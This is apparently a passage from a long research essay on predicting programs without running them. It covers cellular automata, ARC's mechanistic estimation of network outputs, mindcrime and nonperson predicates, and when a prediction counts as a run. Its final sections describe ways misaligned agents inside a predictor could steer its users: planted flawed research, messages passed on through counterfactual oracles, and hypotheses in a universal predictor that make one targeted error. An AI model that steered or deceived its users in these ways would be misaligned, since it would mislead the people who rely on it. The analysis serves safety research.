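Rule 90 looks as complicated as many other automata but has an algebraic shortcut. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. After two steps, a cell depends only on the cells two places to either side, because its own starting value counts twice and cancels. The same cancellation happens whenever the number of steps is a power of 2. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells 1,024 places to its left and right started as 1. Comparing those two starting values gives the exact answer without the 524,800 updates otherwise needed.

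A predictor could skip a loop in D in the same way if it found the right formula. No general method exists for finding such a formula, and many loops won't have one.

The predictor can also work without knowing the exact rainfall total. D turns the total into a number of pumps, and any total under 900 millimetres gives one pump. Suppose the predictor reads part of the records and estimates the total at 870, with a standard error of 20. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance that the total is under 900 is 93%, so the predictor can be fairly confident of a 1 without adding up all the records. If the estimate had been 895, the chance would have been only 60%. The predictor needs a more precise estimate when the total is closer to a boundary.

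Some automata whose details look random also have simple coarse behaviour. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if one neighbour is the only 1 among the three. Most starting rows produce an irregular pattern, but it is easy to predict whether three particular cells in a row will all be 1. Three 1s in a row can arise only from five in a row on the step before, five only from seven, and so on. The three cells will therefore all be 1 after 1,000 steps only if the 2,003 cells centred on them all started as 1, which anyone can check on the starting row without simulating a single step.

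Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) searched systematically for coarse descriptions of cellular automata. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that determined later block values from earlier ones alone. They found one for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata, including Rule 110. So a process can be irreducible in its details and still have a coarse description that is easy to predict.

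This is less helpful if the predictor already has a question. In the Rule 146 example, the coarse description correctly predicts that almost no block will be all 1s, but few people would want to know that. Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose any grouping that worked, whereas the town needs to know about pumps. D happens to be easier to predict because it ends by sorting totals into three wide bands. A program that used the same records but printed the last digit of the total would be much harder to predict.

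Statistics from similar programs are a third source of weights, but using them assumes that the program resembles ones that have been run. An overview by a researcher at ARC shows how this can go wrong. In its example, each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone factors 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and finds that 520 have an even count and 480 have an odd one. Assuming that the rest follow the same pattern gives an estimate of 40/1,000 = 0.04. Treating each unfactored number as an independent fair coin, with an expected score of zero, gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004, which is much closer to the truth.

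The second estimate also depends on assumptions. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores balance out in the long run, but they have not proved that different numbers' scores are unrelated in the way the estimate requires. The coin assumption also gives only a credence of 0.5 for any single number, so an argument that precisely estimates an average over a billion cases may leave each case as uncertain as before.

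### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC has tried to estimate the average output of a neural network accurately without running it. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the goal of doing better than this. A mechanistic estimate, as ARC calls it, uses the network's weights and does not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

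In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple type of network with random weights without running it. Each layer takes a list of n numbers, combines them using a grid of weights, and usually replaces any negative result with zero. The average is over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, with the weights held fixed.

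One can calculate the average output of a single-unit network without sampling inputs. If the input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

For a whole network, Wu and colleagues carry a summary of the possible values from layer to layer:

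1. They start with the distribution of the inputs, which they know exactly.
2. At each grid of weights, they work out the new averages and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. More detailed versions also track third- and fourth-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.
3. Where the network replaces negatives with zero, they approximate the effect on the summary with a series and drop the later terms.
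4. At the last layer, they read off the average.

Wu and colleagues prove that sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε, while their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and a slightly different class of functions in place of the zero rule, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². In experiments with 256 numbers per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The experimenters ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to get the true averages for comparison.

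The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer would exceed a threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, which would almost certainly not occur in 5,695 runs.

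ARC says its methods break down as networks get deeper, which is their main weakness so far. In 2026 it started a public contest to improve them. The first full phase used networks with 32 hidden layers. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* by AIcrowd, which runs the contest. For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, partly to give ARC's approach a better chance.

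*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant, cites a measurement in which the advantage of ARC's third-order method over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32. One explanation in the survey is that the errors at each layer neither grow nor fade, so they accumulate. The survey is not strong evidence, because its author used a language model to digest the entries and the leading teams had published nothing.

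The outputs of trained networks are harder to estimate than those of random ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make particular complicated departures important. ARC hopes to follow the training process to help identify which departures the estimator should track.

The predictor may need some kind of hint. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no fast method of reading the code reveals more than running it would. If someone scrambled D this way, the predictor could no longer skip loops or estimate a total from part of the records. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it is also given information about how the network got its weights. D's predictor would presumably need similar information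 about how the engineers wrote D.

Wu and colleagues can predict, with little computation, the output of an unrun program that averages a network's outputs over 17 billion inputs. ARC's method does this by replacing a great many runs with one pass over a summary. If a program runs the network only once, on a known input, there is no spread to summarise. The average at each layer is just the layer's actual value, so working through the layers is the same as running the network. There may therefore be no comparable shortcut for a program like D, which runs once on fixed data.

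### Does a formal goal require simulating the universe?

QACI defines its goal in terms of whole universes that run from their beginnings to the moment when the person saves an answer. *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning*, an online post, objects that no AI could use such a definition, however intelligent. A computer inside the universe is too small to hold an exact copy of everything. An approximate copy goes wrong because the atmosphere and many other systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow into large ones. The post suggests rewriting such definitions to work on a limited region of space and time, with conditions at its edges, so that the AI could start from the middle of history.

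Leake's first answer was that there might be enough computing power after all. The part of the universe that could have affected us is supposedly much smaller than the part we could eventually reach, so a future quantum computer might have room to simulate our past. The main difficulty would be finding the right initial state. Her second answer, from her dialogue about Shinji, was that the AI can make reasonable guesses without the simulation. She doesn't know what her neighbour was thinking at noon yesterday, but he was more likely to be thinking about French things than Korean things, and about his own family than hers. An AI could likewise keep a probability distribution over what its goal might be, refine it over time, and choose actions that do well on average.

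The critic agreed that this removed the original objection but still rejected the answer about computing power. The critic wrote that no computer will ever work out, to five decimal places, the air temperature 500 feet above a certain point on the ocean at the moment the apple touched Newton's head. Leake replied that chaos is no obstacle to an exact simulation with the right starting state, since it gets every decimal place right. The critic doubted that the universe would ever have room for such a simulation.

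Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe can contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a computer could reproduce the universe's behaviour and that the universe could contain any computer, with as much memory as it needs. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions. His result counters the argument that self-simulation is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help an AI that has finite memory and doesn't know the initial state.

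Only Leake's second answer works, because an AI can use a definition without evaluating it. How well it can use QACI's definition depends on how accurately it could guess the output.

### How good could the guesses be?

Chaos limits some predictions. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, they grow tenfold in about 6.6 days, so measuring the weather ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week. Nobody will forecast a particular afternoon next year this way, but anyone in London can predict that July will be warmer than January. The neighbour's language and family are predictable like the seasons, but what he was thinking at exactly noon may have depended on a noise in the street.

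In QACI, the score S(a) of an action is an average over many hypotheses about the universe, which should make it easier to predict. If many of these hypotheses differ only in things like street noises, the effects of those differences will partly cancel. For the same reason, the share of heads in a million coin tosses is easier to predict than the result of one toss. But the definition gives more weight to simple hypotheses, and if a few of them have most of the weight, there may not be much cancelling.

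Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel. Leake's plan lets the person pass notes through a long chain of intervals, and a prediction of the final answer depends on what they conclude along the way. Suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of being right about the important conclusions in each interval, and that its mistakes are independent and never corrected. After 1,000 intervals, the chance that it has made no mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The real figure might be higher, since a careful person would notice and correct some wrong conclusions, or lower, because the later intervals are about questions that nobody has ever thought about for that long.

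The guesses would probably be most reliable where almost any reflective person would reach the same conclusion, such as that torture should get a very low score. They would be least reliable in ranking unfamiliar plans that all seem good, which Leake's AI would have to do to find the action with the highest score.

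## Could the prediction itself contain minds that suffer?

Leake's guess about what her neighbour was thinking at noon harmed nobody. A much more accurate prediction would require a detailed model of him, and a detailed enough model might have thoughts and feelings of its own. If it did, predicting the output of a computation could cause the same harm that people meant to avoid by not running it.

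D only adds up rainfall, so it raises no such worry. Suppose the engineers have also written V, a program that simulates the town's 5,000 residents, brain cell by brain cell, through a week of flooding. It prints 1, 2 or 3 to show which of three evacuation plans saves the most lives. Like D, it is deterministic and contains all its own data. If simulated people can suffer, running V would put 5,000 people through a flood and drown some of them. So the engineers don't run V and instead use a predictor to estimate which number it would print.

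Philosophers disagree about whether simulated people can suffer. Many think a mind depends on how a system is organised, so the right program would have experiences on any suitable machine. Others think a mind requires living tissue. If the second group is right, V is harmless however anyone runs it.

Nick Bostrom named the problem mindcrime in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various situations, and destroys them once they yield no more useful information, as scientists do with laboratory rats. The harm takes place inside the AI's processing, so people who watched only what the AI did in the world might see nothing wrong.

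### The best model of a person

*Nonperson Predicates* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) compares predicting people to predicting planets. Early models of the planets used cycles on top of cycles and didn't look much like the solar system. Later models tracked a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, and were accurate enough for astronomers to infer Neptune's existence from small errors in the predicted path of Uranus. An AI that tries to predict people may also move from rough rules to a moment-by-moment simulation. It will try to explain what people do and say, including what they say about their own experience, and the model that does this best may be detailed enough to be a person.

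If a prediction contains a person, that person doesn't have to be the one the AI is modelling. An imperfect model of Yudkowsky might be someone else who thinks he is Yudkowsky. If asked whether he was conscious, he would say yes for much the same reasons as the original. There would also be more than one of him, because a predictor tries many hypotheses about each person and discards those that fail. Yudkowsky asks what happens if the discarded hypotheses are people who die when the AI disproves them.

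Useful predictions of people don't always require this much detail. Leake's guess didn't, and neither do a novelist's guesses about how a character would react. The danger is greatest when the question is hard and the predictor has a lot of computing power. Christiano's process of reflection and QACI both fit this description, since each contains at least one person who thinks for a very long time.

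Language models are the nearest existing case, because developers train them to predict text, which often means predicting what a character would say next. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives agency, theory of mind and self-awareness as necessary conditions for an AI to be a person, and finds the evidence on whether current language models meet them surprisingly inconclusive. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), Jonathan Birch warns that mimicry and role-play will lead millions of users to credit these characters with human-like consciousness, but he also takes seriously the possibility that the system producing them has a very different kind of consciousness. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks whether a user is addressing the trained model, a running copy of it, or the thread of one conversation. None of this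 shows that the characters suffer. A character's complaint of pain is weak evidence, because a system that has learned from human writing would produce such complaints whether or not anything suffered.

### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test N that takes a program p and returns 0 or 1. The result 0 means that p is definitely not a person, and 1 means that it might be. The requirement is

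if p is a person, then N(p) = 1.

For a program that isn't a person, either result is allowed, because wrongly returning 1 does far less harm than wrongly returning 0. If the test returns 1 for a harmless weather model, the predictor has to look for another tool. If it returns 0 for V, the predictor may create 5,000 people and delete them. Programmers already use tests that allow only one kind of mistake. A type-checking compiler rejects some programs that would have worked, so that it never accepts one with a certain kind of fault.

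Because the test can be cautious, it doesn't require knowing exactly which things are conscious, only being sure that some things aren't. Several partial tests can also be combined. If each meets the requirement, a program is safe as soon as any one of them returns 0. Yudkowsky hoped that quick tests would clear most of the models an AI needs, leaving the difficult tests for models of people. But he suspected that nobody can resolve only half of their confusion about consciousness.

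A test that always returns 1 meets the requirement but clears nothing. Yudkowsky said he had no test better than trivial ones like this. A commenter suggested clearing every function that provably doesn't apply the same operation over and over, on the theory that consciousness is an ongoing process. That test would clear a couple of matrix multiplications, but not D, which has loops, or any model that could predict much about V.

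Clearing a whole subject matter is riskier than it looks. The Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, can carry out any computation. Some enormous starting pattern would therefore carry out V, and a test that cleared every Game of Life pattern would clear V as well.

The test must also avoid creating the minds it is meant to detect. If we ran a model and asked it whether it was conscious, any person in it would already exist. A subtler analysis of V's code might also create people if it had to work out in detail what the residents would think.

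Personhood may also come in degrees. A commenter who cared less about a dog than about a human, and less still about a fly, asked why the test should treat personhood as all or nothing. The word "person" may also be too narrow for mindcrime. A moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, might be able to suffer without being able to say who it is, and a test for persons might miss it.

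People have suggested several ways to avoid needing the test:

- Leave the problem to the AI, which will be clever enough to avoid creating people by the time it can create them. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows this. A human mind may not be the simplest kind that can suffer, so a fairly early AI might create a simpler one by accident. The AI would also have to learn what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious along the way.
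- Accept the harm for the sake of the benefits. Yudkowsky grants that someone might argue this, but he thinks that anyone who would hesitate to kill a million people with a bomb should hesitate here.
- Store each model instead of deleting it, and let it live on later. The AI would still need a test to know which models deserve the storage. Storage also does nothing about the pain that a model has already felt.
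- Make sure that the models have pleasant lives. This might work for a question about what people like for breakfast, but V's question is about who drowns.
- Build an AI that doesn't model minds. It would be no use for predicting V, QACI or Christiano's process.
- Use abstract models that hold probabilities about a person in place of one definite person. Yudkowsky answers that this would be very convenient if it were true. A part of the model with the label "abstract" is still there in the computation, and the parts may interact in whatever way makes a system sentient.

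One commenter proposed forbidding the AI from running certain models while letting it reason about what they would do. Yudkowsky accepted that the distinction was important. The same commenter pointed out that the reasoning is also a computation, so it would have to pass the test too.

### When does a prediction count as a run?

The clearest case is a machine that stores the state of every simulated resident and applies V's rules to each one at every step. If V's residents can suffer at all, they suffer in this machine. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr starts with this kind of simulation and then makes it more efficient.

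Compilers routinely rewrite programs to produce the same result with less work. For V, the result is the number on the screen. If a resident's grief on the last evening can't affect which plan saves the most lives, a good compiler may leave the grief out. One possible answer Regehr lists to his puzzles is that programming languages don't yet treat self-awareness as an effect that a compiler must preserve.

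A method called Hashlife goes further with the Game of Life. It divides the grid into squares and stores how each pattern develops, so that it can move a familiar square forward many steps at once. Influences spread by at most one cell per step, so it can advance one square before distant ones, and two cells that are n cells apart may be up to n steps apart in time. Regehr thinks that a creature in the grid couldn't notice, because the rules of its world would be the same. But if skipping some steps makes no difference to the creature, perhaps skipping all of them makes none either. If a simulated universe provably runs down to a known final state, a program could replace the first state with the last in a single step. Regehr sees only a difference of degree between this and Hashlife.

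Hashlife also differs from the jump to the final state because it must work out how a pattern develops at least once before it can jump a square forward. A Hashlife version of V would have to work out each new state of a resident's brain the first time it arose, and brains rarely repeat themselves exactly. The jump to the final state relies on a proof about the end, such as a proof that V prints 1, which may never involve anything that happened in between and might leave the residents out entirely. One of Regehr's readers made a similar distinction by asking what information a program can return. A program that jumps to the end can't provide any information about what happened to the creatures on the way.

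*Does the simulation argument even need simulations?*, an online post, also reaches the limit, using lazy evaluation. Some programming languages use this method to avoid calculating a value until something needs it. If a simulated recluse never speaks to anyone, the machine can store his initial state and a counter of how many steps he is behind. It would calculate those steps only if somebody phoned him. If nobody outside ever looks at the simulation, the machine can treat everyone this way and do nothing except increase the counter. V on a disk, next to a note that says "one week", is in almost the same condition.

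A predictor may also do work that it later throws away. Regehr's example is Time Warp, a technique in which several processors simulate different regions and some run ahead of the others. If a processor receives a late message that invalidates its work, it goes back and simulates the region again. A resident might therefore be injured twice, or die and then survive on the second attempt. A predictor would raise the same question if it supposed "V prints 2", simulated the residents on that basis and then dropped the supposition, because erasing its notes would not obviously undo what the residents had felt.

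Regehr's preferred answer is the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically describable universe already exists. On this view, a simulation only shows us creatures who have their experiences whether or not anyone runs it, so leaving V unrun would spare nobody. A reader objected that this doesn't settle whether a particular simulation is conscious, any more than the existence of every possible punch settles whether this one hurt. A commenter on *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* gave up a similar view because it would allow someone to run a simulation of hell with a clear conscience, and then add a copy of a real woman to it, since all of that already existed in mathematics.

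### Parts that never move

Suppose somebody has run V and recorded every step, and a second machine replays the recording. The second machine goes through the same states in the same order, but it doesn't calculate any of them. If one state had been different, the machine would still have moved on to the next recorded state.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin based an argument in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) on an imagined machine called Olympia. He supposed that some program makes a computer conscious when it runs on a particular input. Olympia has a row of water troughs and a moving arm that fills and empties them. Its builder arranges the troughs in advance so that, as the arm passes, they match the program's steps on that one input. Olympia only replays those steps, because it would do the same thing if the input had been different.

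Maudlin then adds backup machinery. A copy of the original computer stands beside each trough, ready to take over if the trough is not in the expected state. Olympia would now respond correctly to every input, so it seems to be carrying out the program. But on the chosen input every trough is in the expected state, so the backup machines never move, and Olympia's physical activity is the same as it was without them. If experience depends on what is physically going on, adding idle machines can't have created a mind. Maudlin concludes that carrying out a program can't be what makes something conscious.

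The argument depends on the claim that a machine carries out a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. Chalmers defends this claim most fully in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Hilary Putnam had argued that even a rock carries out every simple program of a certain kind, because one can label the rock's successive states with the program's. Chalmers replied that the labels must also match what the system would do in states it never actually enters. For a complicated program, the system's parts must also depend on one another in the way the program requires. An ordinary computer meets these conditions, but a rock does not.

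Under Chalmers's conditions, replaying V's recording does not carry out V. But anyone who accepts these conditions, and also thinks that V's residents would suffer because of the computation, has to accept that idle parts can determine whether anyone suffers. Idle parts do matter in some cases, since a sprinkler system that never goes off still protects a building. It is harder to believe that someone's pain during the flood could depend on a backup machine that never moved.

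With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Someone could run V this way and get a scrambled 1, which only the holder of a key could read. Without the key, nobody could tell whether the machine was simulating a flood or balancing accounts. Wolpert mentions the philosophical oddities that arise when only a being with the key can understand a simulation's result.

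A commenter on *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* imagined two computers, one simulating Los Angeles in the 1950s and the other performing random operations. Some decoding would turn the random operations into Los Angeles too. The usual answer is that the decoding would then contain all the information about the city. The commenter responded by imagining the first computer's simulation encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data, so that its decoding would be just as large.

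That is a problem for anyone who judges only by the size of the decoding. Chalmers's conditions distinguish the cases better. If the scrambled data for V had described a different town, the encrypted run would have changed to match, whereas random operations would not. A homomorphic encryption key is also far too small to contain 5,000 brains, so the machine must be doing the computation. An encrypted run of V therefore looks like a real run that nobody can inspect.

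A lookup table for V needs only one row, containing "1". Reading it simulates nobody, but whoever filled it in may have run V to get the answer. A table that could hold a conversation would need a row for everything a person might say to it. Messages of 100 characters from a 30-symbol alphabet would alone require about 5 × 10^147 rows. Such a table could answer as a resident of the town would, but it would have none of the intermediate states that Chalmers's conditions require. Any suffering involved in making the table would have happened before anyone read it.

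The predictor might report credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in V's three possible outputs. It could get these numbers from records of real floods, without simulating anyone. It could also get them by running 1,000 slightly different versions of V and counting the results, which would give the 0.3 a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points but involve 5 million simulated people. Running V itself would have involved 5,000 and given the exact answer. So a predictor may do more harm than the run it replaces, even if it only ever gives probabilities.

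### Would the world be different?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel give a mathematical criterion for whether a program is running. Roughly, a program is running if a different output from it would mean a different physical world. They wanted an agent to be able to find itself in a universe by working out where its own code is running, but the criterion applies to other programs too.

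The method begins with a set of assignments, each of which gives every program an output, correct or not. The program D prints 1 in some assignments and 2 in others. A hypothesis is a joint belief about which assignment is correct and what state the physical world is in. This belief can leave D's output completely open, without assigning probabilities to the possible outputs. Kosoy says this is essential, because with ordinary probabilities the method implies that more or less every program is always running.

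An operation called the bridge transform then works out which assignments are compatible with each physical state. If a state is compatible only with assignments in which D prints 1, it reveals D's output. If it is compatible with some assignments in which D prints 1 and others in which D prints 2, D need not be running there.

Kosoy and Appel work out the case of one program with two possible outputs, so ignore D's 3. Let φ₁(x) be the probability of physical state x on the supposition that D prints 1, and φ₂(x) its probability on the supposition that D prints 2. The distance between the two is

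d = ½ Σₓ |φ₁(x) − φ₂(x)|,

which is 0 if the suppositions lead to the same physical predictions and 1 if they have no physical state in common. The highest probability that D is not running is 1 − d. The reason is that the two sets of predictions share a part of size 1 − d, which is the same whatever D prints. The remaining part, of size d, differs with the output.

Take the physical state to be what somebody's notes contain.

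| Situation | Chance the notes say 1 if D prints 1 | Chance the notes say 1 if D prints 2 | d | Highest chance that D is not running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is on a disk and nobody studies it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A predictor guesses 1 after a glance at the code | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A predictor does part of the work and is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A predictor traces every step and is right 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

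The unrun D makes no difference to anything, so the criterion doesn't count it as running. Whether D counts as running inside a predictor depends on how closely the predictor's notes follow D's output. Yudkowsky and Soares had no formula for how strongly an imperfect prediction depends on the thing it predicts. This criterion provides one, if someone can first produce the two sets of physical predictions.

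Those predictions come from the same suppositions that caused trouble before. D can't print 2, so φ₂ describes the world under an impossible condition. The mathematics still works, because the set includes an assignment in which D prints 2, but someone has to decide what the world would be like in that case. When the predictor supposed the two outputs as news, its credences that the town can't pay for two pumps were 0.3 and 0.6. These give d = 0.3, which implies that D has at least a 30% chance of running even though it sits unused on a disk. With the physical world held fixed, both credences were 0.49, so d = 0. The second result is the sensible one, but the formula doesn't specify which way to suppose the outputs.

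The criterion also depends on what one knows. Once a hypothesis includes the fact that D prints 1, that fact counts as physically present in every state. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes the matter subjective and suggest that it may not, because an agent that has learned D's output is part of the physical world, so the world now contains that output. This is reasonable if "running" means that the answer is recorded somewhere, but less so if it means that someone is suffering. A proof that V prints 1, or the one-row lookup table, would put V's answer into the world without simulating anybody.

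One can instead apply the criterion to V's intermediate results. Let V₁₇ be a program that prints the state of the seventeenth resident's brain on the second day. A full simulation's notes would contain something that depends on V₁₇, but the notes of a predictor that found V's answer by a shortcut might not. Kosoy and Appel use a similar idea to define a goal such as making diamonds. Roughly, they count a possible history of the world as real if the programs that calculate its successive states are running. For mindcrime, the question would then be whether the predictor runs the programs that calculate the residents' lives, however it arrives at V's answer.

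Even so, the criterion can't serve as a nonperson predicate, which has to establish that no person is there. Kosoy and Appel point out that the criterion can establish that a program is running but can never rule out that another program is running too, because a closer look at the world could reveal some tiny feature that depends on it.

The theory's account of value fits even worse. For a given set of program outputs, it never allows an agent to prefer a world in which fewer programs run. It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome and that adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse, consequences Kosoy and Appel call odd. They acknowledge that people seem to have preferences that violate this rule and consider several explanations, including that humans don't reason as perfect physicalists and that something is wrong with the theory.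 An agent that followed the theory as it stands might correctly discover that it was running V, but it could not treat the residents' suffering as a reason to stop.

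## Could a hostile agent inside the prediction steer its user?

A simulated person might try to influence whoever is predicting him. Suppose a town's engineers have a program M that simulates a pump dealer, gives him as long as he likes to study the town's rainfall, and prints the number of pumps he recommends. The dealer understands flooding better than anyone in the town, but he hopes to buy the land cheaply after a flood. The engineers think it unwise to run M, so they ask a predictor what it would print, as the simulated dealer has guessed they will.

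Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* outlines research on how a search for good predictors or decision-makers can find some with unintended goals. The first comment on it describes the engineers' problem, with a villain named Dr Nefarious in the dealer's place. If the prediction depends on the dealer's decision, he can choose his recommendation for its effect on the town. He recommends one pump, the predictor reports a 1, and the town builds scheme X and floods. If the prediction doesn't depend on his decision, he has no influence, but the town learns nothing from it about M's output.

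The important property here is the prediction's dependence on the dealer's decision, not its accuracy. A predictor that reports a 1 for every program might be right about M, but it would have reported a 1 whatever the dealer decided. The commenter could see no solution except to avoid asking, which doesn't help someone who needs the answer. He concluded that the predictor isn't at fault, because nobody can specify what they would want it to do in this situation. Demski replied that the problem of hostile agents inside a predictor needs a solution however one classifies it.

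### What the dilemma assumes

The dealer has to know or guess that somebody will predict him, and roughly how they will use the prediction. He has to care about what happens outside M, and the town has to have some option that serves his purposes. The prediction also has to depend on his reasoning.

That last assumption can fail. Suppose the predictor knows only that 60% of dealers in the region recommend two pumps. Like the contractor who ordered two pumps because most towns need them, the predictor is using a correlation, and the dealer's private scheme has no effect on it. A rough prediction can therefore give the town information about M without giving the dealer much influence. The dilemma gets harder to avoid as the predictor follows the dealer's reasoning more closely.

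Influence isn't always harmful either. If the town predicts that a burglar will come through the back door, it locks that door, which the burglar didn't want. The dealer is dangerous because the town treats his number as advice about rain. If the engineers know he wants a flood, they can ignore the number and be no worse off than before they asked. Threats are different because the town would be safer if it couldn't predict them. Someone who can break a dam gains from committing to break it unless the town pays, but only if the town can predict the commitment.

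Another commenter on the prospectus noted that the adversaries people imagine rarely take over their minds, and hoped that an AI could learn to avoid imagining adversaries before it became able to imagine them in dangerous detail. One explanation is that people can't simulate anyone cleverer than themselves. But someone else recalled a religious convert who had been ready to walk away and found that "the poison was already in me". A person can reproduce an argument well enough to be persuaded by it, even if he couldn't have invented it.

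### Documents by a misaligned author

A document that nobody has written yet is also the output of a process that hasn't run. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat language models as predictors of what would appear in their training data. The model takes a prompt as text that has appeared there and infers what sort of world would have produced it. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. If we suppose that somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it is already there today.

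Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictive model for the research that a forum will publish in 2050. The model has to predict who will be writing then. If the writers include misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that people didn't intend), an accurate prediction may be what one of them would publish, such as a plan with a hidden flaw or an argument designed to win over its readers. This can happen even if the model has no bad intentions of its own. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human doing her best to imitate a malign superintelligence. We shouldn't trust what she writes, even though she isn't superintelligent herself.

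Asking for a good document doesn't rule out a hostile author. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the title to that of an ARC technical report, it wrote an introduction presenting the report as a full solution. A prompt like this selects documents presented as solutions, and a misaligned author could write one.

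The counterfactual oracle, which people score only when they haven't read its answer, has a similar weakness. It predicts what somebody will record as the true answer in a world where its answer stays hidden. Suppose the record comes from a keyboard in the engineers' office. If a hostile AI took over the office in that world, it could type a message for people in worlds where they do read the oracle's answers. An accurate oracle would predict that message and so pass it on.

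An alarm that blanks the answer if anything in the predicted world is trying to influence the answer's readers would also blank helpful answers. For example, well-meaning people in that world might run a medical trial and type in the results for our benefit.

### Hostile agents in the predictor's own hypotheses

In all these cases the user asks about a hostile agent or about a world that contains one. In 2016 Christiano argued that one kind of predictor could have the problem whatever the question was. The universal predictor, an ideal method devised by Ray Solomonoff, considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight, and it predicts by averaging. Christiano's argument goes roughly as follows:

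1. Some very short programs describe simple universes that run for long enough to produce intelligent life.
2. The inhabitants may want to influence other worlds, and they can work out that people elsewhere might base important decisions on a universal predictor.
3. A slightly longer program runs one of these universes and reads data from a particular place in it. If the inhabitants put accurate predictions of the user's data there, the program fits that data as well as a true description of the user's world.
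4. When an important decision comes up, they put something else there.

The true description needs extra bits to specify where in the user's world the data come from, whereas the inhabitants can work out for themselves which data are worth predicting. If their program is 5 bits shorter than the true description, it has 32 times the weight, or 97% of their combined weight.

A hostile agent in the user's own world could increase this advantage. In an example from the discussion of Demski's prospectus, such an agent makes a deal with an agent inside one of the predictor's hypotheses. The agent in the user's world publishes a string of bits that only this hypothesis predicts, in return for help later. If every other hypothesis gives each bit a probability of one half, 20 bits raise this hypothesis's weight relative to the others by a factor of about a million.

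A program that predicts a million observations correctly and then misleads the user once has an error rate of about one in a million. Demski points out that an adversary can place a rare error where it does the most damage, so trusting a method's predictions in general is no reason to trust it with decisions. The results about logical inductors and optimal predictors don't rule this out, since they concern long-run behaviour and average errors.

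People have suggested several ways to defeat hostile hypotheses. One relies on the expectation that a program with scheming inhabitants would be longer than one that only describes the world, but Demski says nobody knows how to show this. An accurate description of our world already includes planners, and a short piece of added code might turn any honest program into a treacherous one.

Simulating a civilisation takes a lot of computation, so one could also penalise slow programs. Under a standard rule, doubling a program's running time carries the same penalty as making it one bit longer, so a program that takes a billion times as long is penalised by about 30 bits. This would heavily penalise Christiano's universes. But Demski notes that a program could spread a dangerous calculation over a long period. A limit that allows a fixed amount of computation for each new output also permits something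 as clever as a human, since a brain works at a roughly constant rate.

Michael Cohen has proposed a predictor that answers only when its best hypotheses, perhaps the top 100, agree, and otherwise asks people for more information. If at least one of the 100 is honest and always at least as accurate as the others, the hostile ones can't choose the answer. But they can still block it by disagreeing, and so choose when the system asks for help. Demski considers this objection decisive. A driverless car, for example, might stop to ask just when it needed to swerve. He also thinks that the world is so complicated that any realistic hypothesis will sometimes lose to a lucky rival.

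Nobody can run the universal predictor, and one participant in the discussion doubted that its biases are much related to those of neural networks. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't show how large the danger is for a predictor people could build. The argument is a more direct problem for QACI, whose definition also gives more weight to simple hypotheses.

### Choosing from a list

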